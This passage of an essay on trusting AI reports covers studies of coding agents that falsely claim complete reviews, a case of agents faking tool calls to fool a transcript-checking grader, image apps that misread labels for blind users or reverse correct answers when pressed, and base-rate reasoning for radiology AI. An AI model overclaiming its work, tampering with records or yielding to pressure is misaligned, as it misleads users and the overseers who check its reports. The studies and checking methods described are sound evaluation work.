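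Newer models still sometimes make claims of this kind. For the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, open a file or query a database but gave it no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result on 87 percent of the prompts, and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 95 percent. Anthropic built the set from prompts that an earlier model had failed, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is probably lower.

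Most coding agents do have tools. The harder question is whether they did as much with them as they report.

### Reviews of a hundred files or more

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a test that gave twelve models five long review tasks and compared each final report with its transcript. The tasks were to audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a company's servers, decide whether a payments program was ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and turn a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each task had between 100 and 519 files and one to four planted defects, such as code that stored full card numbers.

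The researchers wanted tasks that an agent could finish, so they confirmed that all the files for any one task fitted together in the context of each of the eight commercial models. These models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and the other four, whose weights anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Nothing in the prompts encouraged cheating, and the researchers asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

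A file counted as touched if a tool call returned at least one line found in no other file. One such line from a search was enough, and lines that reached a helper agent also counted, but the file's name alone did not. Even among the runs that touched every file by this generous standard, about 18 percent read less than half of the lines.

Even so, 67.9 percent of runs left at least one file untouched. A language model sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews into three groups. When the researchers repeated the sorting, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91 percent of the reports. In 52.8 percent of incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both kinds of report as misleading, for a headline figure of 80.4 percent. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude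 Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example they describe, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |
| Agent left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42% |
| Agent disclosed the gap | 152 | 77% |

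Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58 versus 32 percent). They missed more because they had read less, not because of the false claim itself, and the rows also contain different mixtures of tasks. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, which had hard-to-find defects. But a reader who sees a disclosed gap knows that more checking is needed, unlike a reader who sees a false claim of full review.

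An agent's claim of full review should multiply a programmer's odds that the review was complete by at most about 1.9. Agents with incomplete reviews made the claim 52.8 percent of the time, so even if all 366 agents that touched every file also made it, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.528. Under that generous assumption, 775 agents made the claim, and it was true for 47 percent of them. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

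By the same calculation, at most 39 percent of GPT-5.6-terra's claims of full review were true (18 of 46), compared with at most 69 percent of Grok-4.6's (18 of 26). Grok's figure could be higher because it seldom claimed full review falsely. When it hadn't reviewed everything, it usually didn't mention the gap, so a programmer using Grok would have to treat a report that doesn't mention coverage as a warning.

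### Requiring helper agents

A long review is easier to finish when several agents share it. In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to use helpers in 600 runs and prohibited helpers in another 600. With helpers, the average share of files touched rose from 87 to 97 percent, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50 to 70 percent.

Helpers reduced the share of all reports that mislead from 46 to about 31 percent, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. This share matters most to a programmer who receives a report without knowing whether the review was complete. The researchers correctly conclude that helpers did not make the reports more honest, since the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81 to 94 percent. Helpers are still worth having, although the remaining gaps are harder to learn about from the report.

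### Reports in real projects

Developers' everyday requests differ from a 519-file review. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with cases where a developer challenged a statement about the work and the agent admitted that the statement was wrong or unsupported. This gave 339 claims, which they sorted into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

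| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", although the changes had gone to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A to-do list said to have grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A definite cause given for silent audio, with no test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version called "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check of the old one |

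Few of these agents had invented their work. The agent that wrote "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, but had sent the result to a place where the developer's request did not apply. Another agent had to show that a plugin would start. It ran the plugin alone, with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. It then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Checking only whether the agent had run a test would not have revealed the problem.

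People don't challenge every false statement, so these cases can't show how common such statements are. To estimate this, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 work reports against the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 percent, and two or more in 100 of those. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and companies' private projects may differ.

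After a developer challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. Half of the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. These figures include repairing the software as well as correcting the statement, but leave out the time people spent thinking between messages. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18 percent in other sessions, though some of that was surely annoyance at software that still didn't work.

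### An automatic check

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the transcript that led up to it. Its instructions follow the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent on macro-F1, compared with 80.42 percent for the simple request. An F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of cases the detector catches), and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 percent for the simple request, and 91 percent of its alarms were right.

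The published rates imply that about one in five of all the claims was unfaithful, compared with about one in thirty of those FaithDetector did not flag. This is a useful reduction, although the researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Some false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, which the command normally does, because nobody had checked that the file existed.

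### A test in which false reports were rare

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, got a much more reassuring result. Each agent received a small project and a one-line instruction. It could do the job the right way or take a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check recorded which one it chose. Parikh tested fourteen combinations of model and coding tool. In 12 runs, most of them never both took the shortcut and reported the job done, while OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

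The size of the task explains part of the difference. Reading 240 proofs is slow and tedious, while changing a small project properly may take little more effort than faking it. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so they used a larger one and spread the evidence across many files. The rates they report are for demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to every request.

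The definitions also differ. Parikh counted runs in which an agent took the shortcut and reported success, as a share of all runs. The 80.4 percent in OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete reviews only, and includes agents that simply did not mention the gap. Of all its runs, 55 percent ended in misleading reports and 36 percent in explicit false claims. Yang's standard is stricter in another way, because one unsupported sentence in an otherwise accurate report is enough to fail. An agent that did the right work but miscounted a to-do list would fail Yang's test and pass Parikh's.

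Twelve runs are also too few to rule out a fairly common fault. An agent that made false reports in 22 percent of runs would still have a 5 percent chance of making none in 12.

Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with their command logs, looking for agents that claimed tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. The same model can also behave differently in different coding tools. When a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without comment in three of six replies in one tool and in all six in another, so a programmer who changes tools can't assume that the old track record still applies.

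### What the developers count

Companies that build these models now look for false completion claims themselves. Anthropic examined 886 of its staff's everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 16 (1.8 percent), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In another 41 it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in three it invented details it had never observed.

In one of the 16, the model had rebuilt a revenue report and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". It had checked the program's structure without running it, and the program failed as soon as the user tried it. In one of the 41, the model was watching a new release for errors and reported none, because it had searched for only one error name while 77,000 errors accumulated under another. In a security test, the model invented a detail about how two stored passwords would interfere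 with each other, but the session it had opened to test this contained no activity.

The 1.8 percent can't be compared with the 37 percent from Yang's study. Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, and a report that left something out might not have counted as either. The 886 uses probably also include many in which the model had little work to report.

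Changes between versions can be large. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the same system card, Anthropic found dishonest summaries of code in 4.6 percent of cases, down from 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. A programmer cannot work out from these findings how likely a particular report is to be false, but together they make it unreasonable to assume that the problem has gone away.

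### Checking one report against its transcript

One OverclaimBench task was to decide whether a payments program made up of 221 modules, or files of code, was ready for release. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and "traced all 61 registered API routes and 20 workers" (routes are the addresses where the program receives requests from other programs, and workers are its background jobs). It also listed kinds of code it had inspected, including the code for refunds and payouts.

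A programmer can check a coding agent's report by splitting it into separate claims and deciding, before opening the transcript, what the transcript must contain if each claim is true.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It enumerated 221 modules | A list of 221 files in a tool result | True |
| It compiled them | A command that compiles every file | True, but compiling a file doesn't put its text in the model's context |
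| It traced 61 routes and 20 workers | The code for each one in tool results | The numbers are right, but "traced" could mean several things |
| It inspected the code for refunds, payouts and so on | The text of the relevant files | Needs a check of each file |
| It reviewed the whole program (implied) | Text from all 221 files | False: it opened 136 |

The last row matters most, and no sentence in the report corresponds to it. Nothing the agent wrote about its coverage was clearly false, but a manager would naturally assume that it had read the whole program, when it had seen only 40 percent of the lines. It found two of the four planted defects, and one of the two it missed was in a file it never opened. The code in that file showed customers a running balance that ignored whether an entry added or subtracted money.

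After checking what a report contains, the programmer also has to ask what a reader would assume from it and look for evidence that those assumptions are true. A list of the files the agent never opened is a good place to start, and a short program can produce it from the transcript.

Claude Opus 5 did the same task several times. In one run it opened 175 files and wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". In another it opened 167 files and said it had read about 100 in full and only searched the rest for particular problems. The first review was better because it found three defects instead of two, but only the second report would have told the manager which files someone still needed to read. The same model wrote both reports, which is also a reason not to rely on a model's name when deciding whether to trust its report.

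### Whether sincerity matters if the report is accurate

OverclaimBench is designed to disregard the agent's intent. A manager about to release a payments program needs to know whether 85 files are unread, and it makes no difference to the customers whether the agent meant to hide this. Lackey's example of a consistent liar whose lies happen to be true suggests that people can learn from an insincere source, and a reliabilist would agree that accuracy is what counts.

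The terra report shows that accurate sentences are not enough. A sincere colleague would also mention the unread files, because she knows you would want to know about them. People who rely on her report rely on this habit as much as on her honesty about each fact. But disclosure doesn't have to depend on sincerity. If the coding tool listed the unopened files under every report, the manager would know about them whatever the agent wrote.

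Where I think sincerity still matters is in predicting errors.

Users need to know whether an agent is just as reliable when nobody will check its work, because most track records come from tasks that somebody could check. A thermometer gives the same reading either way, but a person who wants to look diligent is more careful when someone is watching, so her record under supervision overstates how reliable she is alone.

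Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations of overclaiming, which they did not test. Neither requires an intention to deceive. Training may reward reports that only look complete, because the grader can't tell them from reports that are. OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for o3's false claims about its own actions. Alternatively, the training tasks may be so easy that agents always finish them, so a model can learn to report completion without learning to base the report on the work it did. On either explanation, false reports should be most common on long and tedious jobs, which are also the jobs people least want to check. OpenAI has rewarded models for admitting failure since o3, but this has not been enough, as 93.6 percent of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

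Another experiment in Anthropic's June card suggests that an agent's report can depend on how its instructions are worded, as well as on what it did. Models solved problems using the company's internal data, where they could come across leaked answers. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention in its final explanation that it had done so. This is a reason to test agents in situations where an honest report would make them look bad, though it doesn't establish that the models intended to conceal anything.

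In the same experiment, the models nearly always admitted what they had seen when asked directly in a follow-up message. So asking "Which files did you not open?" takes little effort and may well help, although the answer is another report that needs checking. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts, so that users would not have to ask.

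### Trust in the agent or trust in the record

Once a programmer has counted 136 opened files in the transcript, her belief about how many files the agent opened rests on the transcript rather than the agent's report. That makes it an instrument-based belief, so she needs some reason to think that the program running the agent records every tool call and that the agent can't alter the record.

The user usually has a record that doesn't depend on the agent's word, because the program that carries out the agent's requests logs each one as it runs. But if the agent can edit that record, it is only another report by the agent. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents expected a scoring program to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering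 with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A transcript that nobody reads also gives the programmer little reason to trust the report. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, the transcript was available, but the false statement came to light only when a developer objected. A programmer can reasonably rely on a report she hasn't checked herself if colleagues or a detector check reports routinely, much as a driver relies on a fuel gauge that a garage maintains, because she is then trusting the people and programs that do the checking. If nobody checks, the possibility of checking gives her no reason to think that the report is true.

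Even a complete and tamper-proof transcript is mainly evidence about what the agent accessed. Agents in OverclaimBench reported 83 percent of the planted defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and only 2 percent when they had not. So agents almost always needed all the relevant lines to report a defect, but even when they had them, they missed about one in six defects.

Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a proof with a faulty step and asked whether the proof was sound. In some reports approving it, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The transcript would have confirmed that the model received every line, but not that it read each one accurately, so a mathematician would still need a test with known errors, like the programmer's folders with hidden passwords.

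## Image descriptions for blind users who cannot check them

A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle and hears "200 mg" usually has no record to check, unlike a programmer who doubts a coding agent and can open its transcript. Apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI describe a photograph and answer questions about it, and the phone reads the answer aloud. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, a service that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call.

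*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study that gave 20 blind and low-vision people a similar app and collected 551 diary entries. Participants most often wanted to identify something, such as a variety of apple, or to read text, including prescriptions and tax documents. One woman used the app while running on a treadmill to check that her guide dog was still nearby, and another participant tried it on a crossing light.

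A user can tell by touch that she is holding a bottle, but not what dose the label gives. She could ask a neighbour to read the label, but she would then give up the independence and privacy that the app offers. Someone with low vision may be able to confirm a colour or a large shape but not to read small print.

### Two weeks of trust ratings

The app sent each photograph to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and returned a one-sentence description. Participants could then ask questions before rating how much they trusted the information. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean trust rating of 3.75 out of 5 for 60 entries from six participants. That report was preliminary, and the mean in the full results was 3.76.

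The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs. They found no errors in 92 percent of the opening descriptions, but its answers to questions were much less accurate. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph. The app answered 468 of them, and 122 of those answers (26 percent) were wholly or partly false. Of the 118 answers about text, 54 contained something false, such as a wrong cooking time or medicine dose. The app tended to answer confidently even when the text was unreadable.

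The trust ratings barely reflected this. Only 26 of 446 ratings (6 percent) fell in the two lowest of the five grades. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one rating covered a whole conversation and about a third of the entries contained no conversation. But low ratings typically came from people who found out at once that an answer was wrong. One man asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it, and the app said no, but a friend could see the mould. Without the friend, he might well have rated the same false answer a 4. The mean of 3.76 therefore measures how trustworthy the app seemed to people who could not see most of its mistakes.

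These users were experienced, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be just as hard to notice without sight. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people who accepted an image recogniser's output were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right.

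### How people check

Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, studied how 11 blind people questioned Be My AI, first in a laboratory and then for ten days in daily life. Participants counted at least 286 of the 363 daily-life conversations as successful. That figure has the same weakness as the trust ratings, because someone who cannot see a washing machine's dial may count a wrong reading of it as a success.

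Users can catch some errors by using what they already know. When the app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the user knew that the salad couldn't be that old. She probably wouldn't have noticed a date that was wrong by three days. In *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), 19 users reported that checking was easiest when they already knew something about the subject, which is also when they need the app least.

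Touch is a good way to check where something is. In Zamiri Zeraati's study, a participant looking for an exit door could follow the app's directions and use her cane to find out whether they were right. Print is hard to check by touch, and participants checked text less often than locations. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

Other people look for a second source. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant scans the barcode on a can and then checks whether the AI's description matches. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and accepts the answer "bottle" if the app gives it three times. Some people check with a second app.

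Several of Zamiri Zeraati's participants asked a sighted person for help with medication. Dey's interviewees also preferred a human for medical, financial and navigation questions. This is sensible, but as Dey and colleagues point out, it assumes that users can tell in advance which questions will matter.

Confirming that an answer is accurate doesn't reveal what it left out. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), sighted researchers described 3D models to ten blind and low-vision people, who then proposed a change to each model. The descriptions gave participants an accurate general idea of the models but left out details the participants had not known to ask about.

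### Live video and asking again

For *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), Chang, Natalie and colleagues accompanied eight blind or low-vision people as they used ChatGPT's video mode, in which the user talks to the model while the phone's camera runs. The mode was useful when the scene was still and the answer was in view. For example, it told a man how to tilt a chocolate bar to reduce the glare, then read him the label.

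ChatGPT was much less reliable at alerting users without being asked. One participant said he would rotate a spice jar, and ChatGPT said it would tell him when it could see the main label. He turned the jar all the way round and heard nothing. Another participant suspected that ChatGPT described new things only when he asked. It told him that it could see the camera feed in real time and would describe things as he moved, but it said nothing when he panned around the room.

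Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, recorded the same difference when a blind woman searched a blanket for a stain, once with a voice agent and once with a sighted volunteer. The volunteer acted unprompted on what came into view, and the agent did not. This is a single pair of recordings, but the difference affects what users can infer from silence. If you ask a watching volunteer to warn you about obstacles and hear nothing, you have some evidence that the path is clear, but silence from a system that speaks only when you speak to it gives you none.

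ChatGPT displayed a warning against using the video mode for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety, but it disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it. Sighted users therefore received a defeater that many blind users did not.

Asking "Are you sure?" can turn a correct description into a wrong one. A woman in Chang's study held up two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly said that both were ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and then insisted that the label said peppermint citrus. In Zamiri Zeraati's study, Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the user asked whether it was actually $69.99. The app agreed, this time correctly, but the researchers could not tell whether it had analyzed the picture again. If an app accepts true and false suggestions equally often, its agreement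 has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that a suggestion is true.

A second question is a better check if it doesn't suggest an answer. One of Zamiri Zeraati's participants repeats her question about a colour to see whether she keeps getting the same reply. Repeating the question can reveal random errors, but not a consistent one, such as always reporting navy as black.

### Showing several descriptions

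Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to make comparison easier. They asked 15 blind and low-vision participants to judge descriptions of nine difficult images each, including blurred photographs and complicated charts. Participants got a single description for three of the images and a list of nine descriptions for another three, with three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the rest, they got summaries that combined nine such descriptions and showed where the models disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to name any claims that seemed unreliable.

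| | One description | List of nine | Summaries of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable claims flagged (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged by mistake (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The summaries helped people spot errors as well as making them more suspicious. Leaving aside matters of opinion, 91 of the 104 claims that people flagged with the summaries were flagged correctly (88 percent), compared with 18 of 23 (78 percent) with one description. But nine descriptions contain more false claims than one does, so part of the increase in flags came from having more errors to find. Chen and colleagues also chose images that are hard for models to describe, so the same drop in confidence might be excessive for a clear photograph of a soup can.

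With the summaries, people relied on inconsistency for 112 of their 118 flags. This sometimes misled them. One participant rejected a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. If all nine descriptions had shared a mistake, people would have had no inconsistency to notice.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a user asks two apps whether a shirt has a stain on it, and each app gets 20 of every 100 shirts wrong. If their errors are independent, the second app is wrong on 20 percent of the shirts that the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on four shirts. Both are right on 64, and they disagree on the other 32. When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94 percent of the time.

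Now suppose the second app repeats 75 percent of the first one's errors. Both are then wrong about the same 15 shirts. Each app alone is wrong about five more, which leaves 75 that both get right. The apps therefore agree on 90 shirts and are right about 75 of them.

| Share of the first app's errors that the second repeats | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreement is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
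| 20% (independent) | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| 75% | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83% |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

In the middle row, agreement adds only three percentage points to the 80 percent accuracy of one app alone. If each app is equally accurate on stained and clean shirts, one report of a stain has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). A second report raises the ratio to 16 if the apps' errors are independent, but only to 5 with the shared errors in the middle row. Disagreement also reveals fewer of the first app's 20 mistakes, five in the middle row compared with 16 when errors are independent.

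The middle row is fairly realistic. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured how much 17 models tended to fail on the same questions about pictures. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the correlation averaged 0.67 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 for models from different families. Suppose two apps are each wrong 20 percent of the time. When the first is wrong, the second would repeat the error about 74 percent of the time if their models are from the same family, and about 62 percent if they aren't. When the two apps agree, they would be right 84 or 85 percent of the time. Bugaud calculates that all 17 models together were worth only about three independent ones.

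Switching to better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Models can also agree without using the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identified 11 questions on which three separately trained vision models confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the image.

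A second source is most useful when its errors have different causes from the first source's. If glare hides part of a label, two apps may misread the same photograph in the same way, so a new photograph from another angle is a better check than a second app. If the model confuses two similar packages, a new photograph may not help. A barcode avoids both problems because it identifies the product without relying on how the package looks.

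### The objection to reductionism

Reductionists require reasons for trusting testimony that don't ultimately rest on more testimony, which seems unfair to blind people. A sighted user can test an app by looking, but a blind user who asks a friend to look is relying on testimony again. If she has no independent reasons, reductionism implies that she isn't justified in believing her shirt is blue, whoever tells her. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement, but it would be insulting to exempt blind adults on the same grounds.

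The reductionist can reply that a blind user can have good reasons to trust a description she can't check, because she can check others from the same source without sight. If an app reports that a door is on the left, she can reach for it. She can photograph a can whose contents she knows, or open an unfamiliar one and taste it. She can judge her friends' reliability in the same way, since she finds out almost immediately whether a friend who warns her of a step is right. Sighted people rely on similarly partial checks for most of what they believe about history or medicine.

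This reply works only if the record is good, and a user can easily overrate an app. Suppose it gives her 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. She can check 25 of them and finds five errors. If she counts the 75 unchecked answers as correct, the app seems to be right 95 percent of the time, but counting only the answers she checked gives the true figure, 80 percent. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites research showing that blind users often blame their own photograph for a wrong answer when little is at stake, so the record can also leave out some of the app's errors.

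The answers she can check may also be easier for the app to get right. In the diary study, GPT-4o was much less accurate about text than in its opening descriptions, so success at finding doors and identifying cans is weak evidence that it reads medicine labels correctly. Fricker's local reductionism allows for this difference, since it implies that a user may be justified in believing the app about the can but not about the dose. Many blind users make a similar distinction when they ask a sighted person to check their medication, so the theory is less harsh than the objection suggests.

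Anti-reductionism gives an informed user little more entitlement to trust an app than reductionism does, although it looks more permissive. Someone who knows that the app's answers about text are often wrong has a defeater for its next such answer, and needs some reason to think that answer is an exception.

### Whether need is enough

Sometimes a user has no good reason to believe a report and nobody else to ask. Suppose a traveller is alone in a hotel corridor with two doors, and her app, which is right 80 percent of the time, says that her room is on the left. It is reasonable for her to try the left door first, because she loses only a few seconds if the app is wrong, and she can find out by trying her key card.

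Her need to find the room does not make the app's report more likely to be true. She would need the room just as much if it were on the right, so her need has a likelihood ratio of 1. She may justifiably believe that the left door is more likely to be hers than the right. That is enough to justify trying her key card there, but not to justify believing that the room is hers.

Need can make it reasonable for a blind user to rely on an app's image description even when a mistake would be dangerous, but only if her alternatives are worse. Someone having an asthma attack may have two inhalers that feel identical, only one of which gives quick relief. If she can't reach anyone, using the one the app picks out may be her best option, even with a 20 percent chance that it is the wrong one. If she is sorting tablets for tomorrow and can call a volunteer tonight, a 20 percent chance of error is a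 good reason to call.

When a phone app reports that the light is green, a blind pedestrian can usually listen for the traffic beside her to start moving, or wait for the lights to change again, so she rarely needs to rely on the app alone when stepping into the road.

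## AI readings of medical scans

A radiologist who reads an AI report of "a suspicious lesion" can check the scan herself, unlike a blind user who relies on an AI to describe a photograph. How far she should trust the report before she looks depends on the kind of system it came from. A narrow detector is a program built for one task, such as finding cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). It usually produces a score or a mark on the image, which somebody then puts into words. A general model, the kind behind chatbots, will describe almost any scan it receives. Researchers have tested some detectors in large trials on the patients they are meant for, but most tests of general models use selected cases.

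### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence about a detector comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but the researchers asked radiologists to display the marks only at the end of their own reading.

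*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, including those that the screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

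| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by 12 percent, but this could be due to chance (the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18).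 The researchers had set out to show only that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20 percent, and they succeeded. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

These results are a track record for radiologists using Transpara, not for Transpara alone. The radiologists often disagreed with it. The researchers told them to recall women whom Transpara placed in roughly the top 1 percent of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of these women.

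Transpara gave no score for 368 examinations, mostly because of software failures, and radiologists read those in the standard way. A general model that doesn't receive an image may still write a complete report, which can mislead readers in a way that a missing score can't.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the people who have a disease, and 95 percent specificity, meaning that it clears 95 percent of those who don't. A clinic uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent have the disease. The detector flags 90 of the 100 people who have the disease and 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Of the 585 people flagged, only 90, or about 15 percent, have the disease.

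The detector is still reliable in the ordinary sense, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. An alarm is also strong evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, twice that of the wrist X-ray system in the first section. But the odds of disease before the alarm were only 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 99. There are so many healthy people that the 5% of them who get false alarms outnumber the 90% of sick people who get correct ones.

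The same detector deserves different degrees of belief in different clinics:

| Share of patients with the disease | Probability of disease after an alarm | Probability of disease after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |

After an alarm in the screening clinic, the clinician should believe that the patient has about a 15 percent chance of having the disease, not that the patient has it. That chance of cancer justifies another test but not treatment. If the second test has the same likelihood ratio and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second positive result raises the probability to 77 percent. The patient should hear the 15 percent figure too, because a false alarm can cause harm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, about a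 German programme, mentions anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures.

In the MASAI trial, the AI program Transpara gave its top score to 3,800 examinations, but radiologists found only 338 cancers in the whole AI group, so at most 9 percent of the top scores belonged to women with a cancer found at screening. The program's makers had set it to give the top score to about a tenth of all examinations, as a signal to look twice, so this low share isn't a defect. Of the women whom radiologists recalled, 30.5 percent had cancer.

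The example also raises a problem for a reliabilist who asks only how often a process yields true beliefs. Believing whatever the detector reports yields a true belief about 95 percent of the time, but believing its alarms does so only 15 percent of the time, and believing its all-clears 99.9 percent of the time. When a woman receives an alarm, the detector's high overall accuracy gives her doctor little reason to believe it. So a reliabilist needs to judge each kind of report separately, in the population where people use the detector.

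### General models on difficult scans

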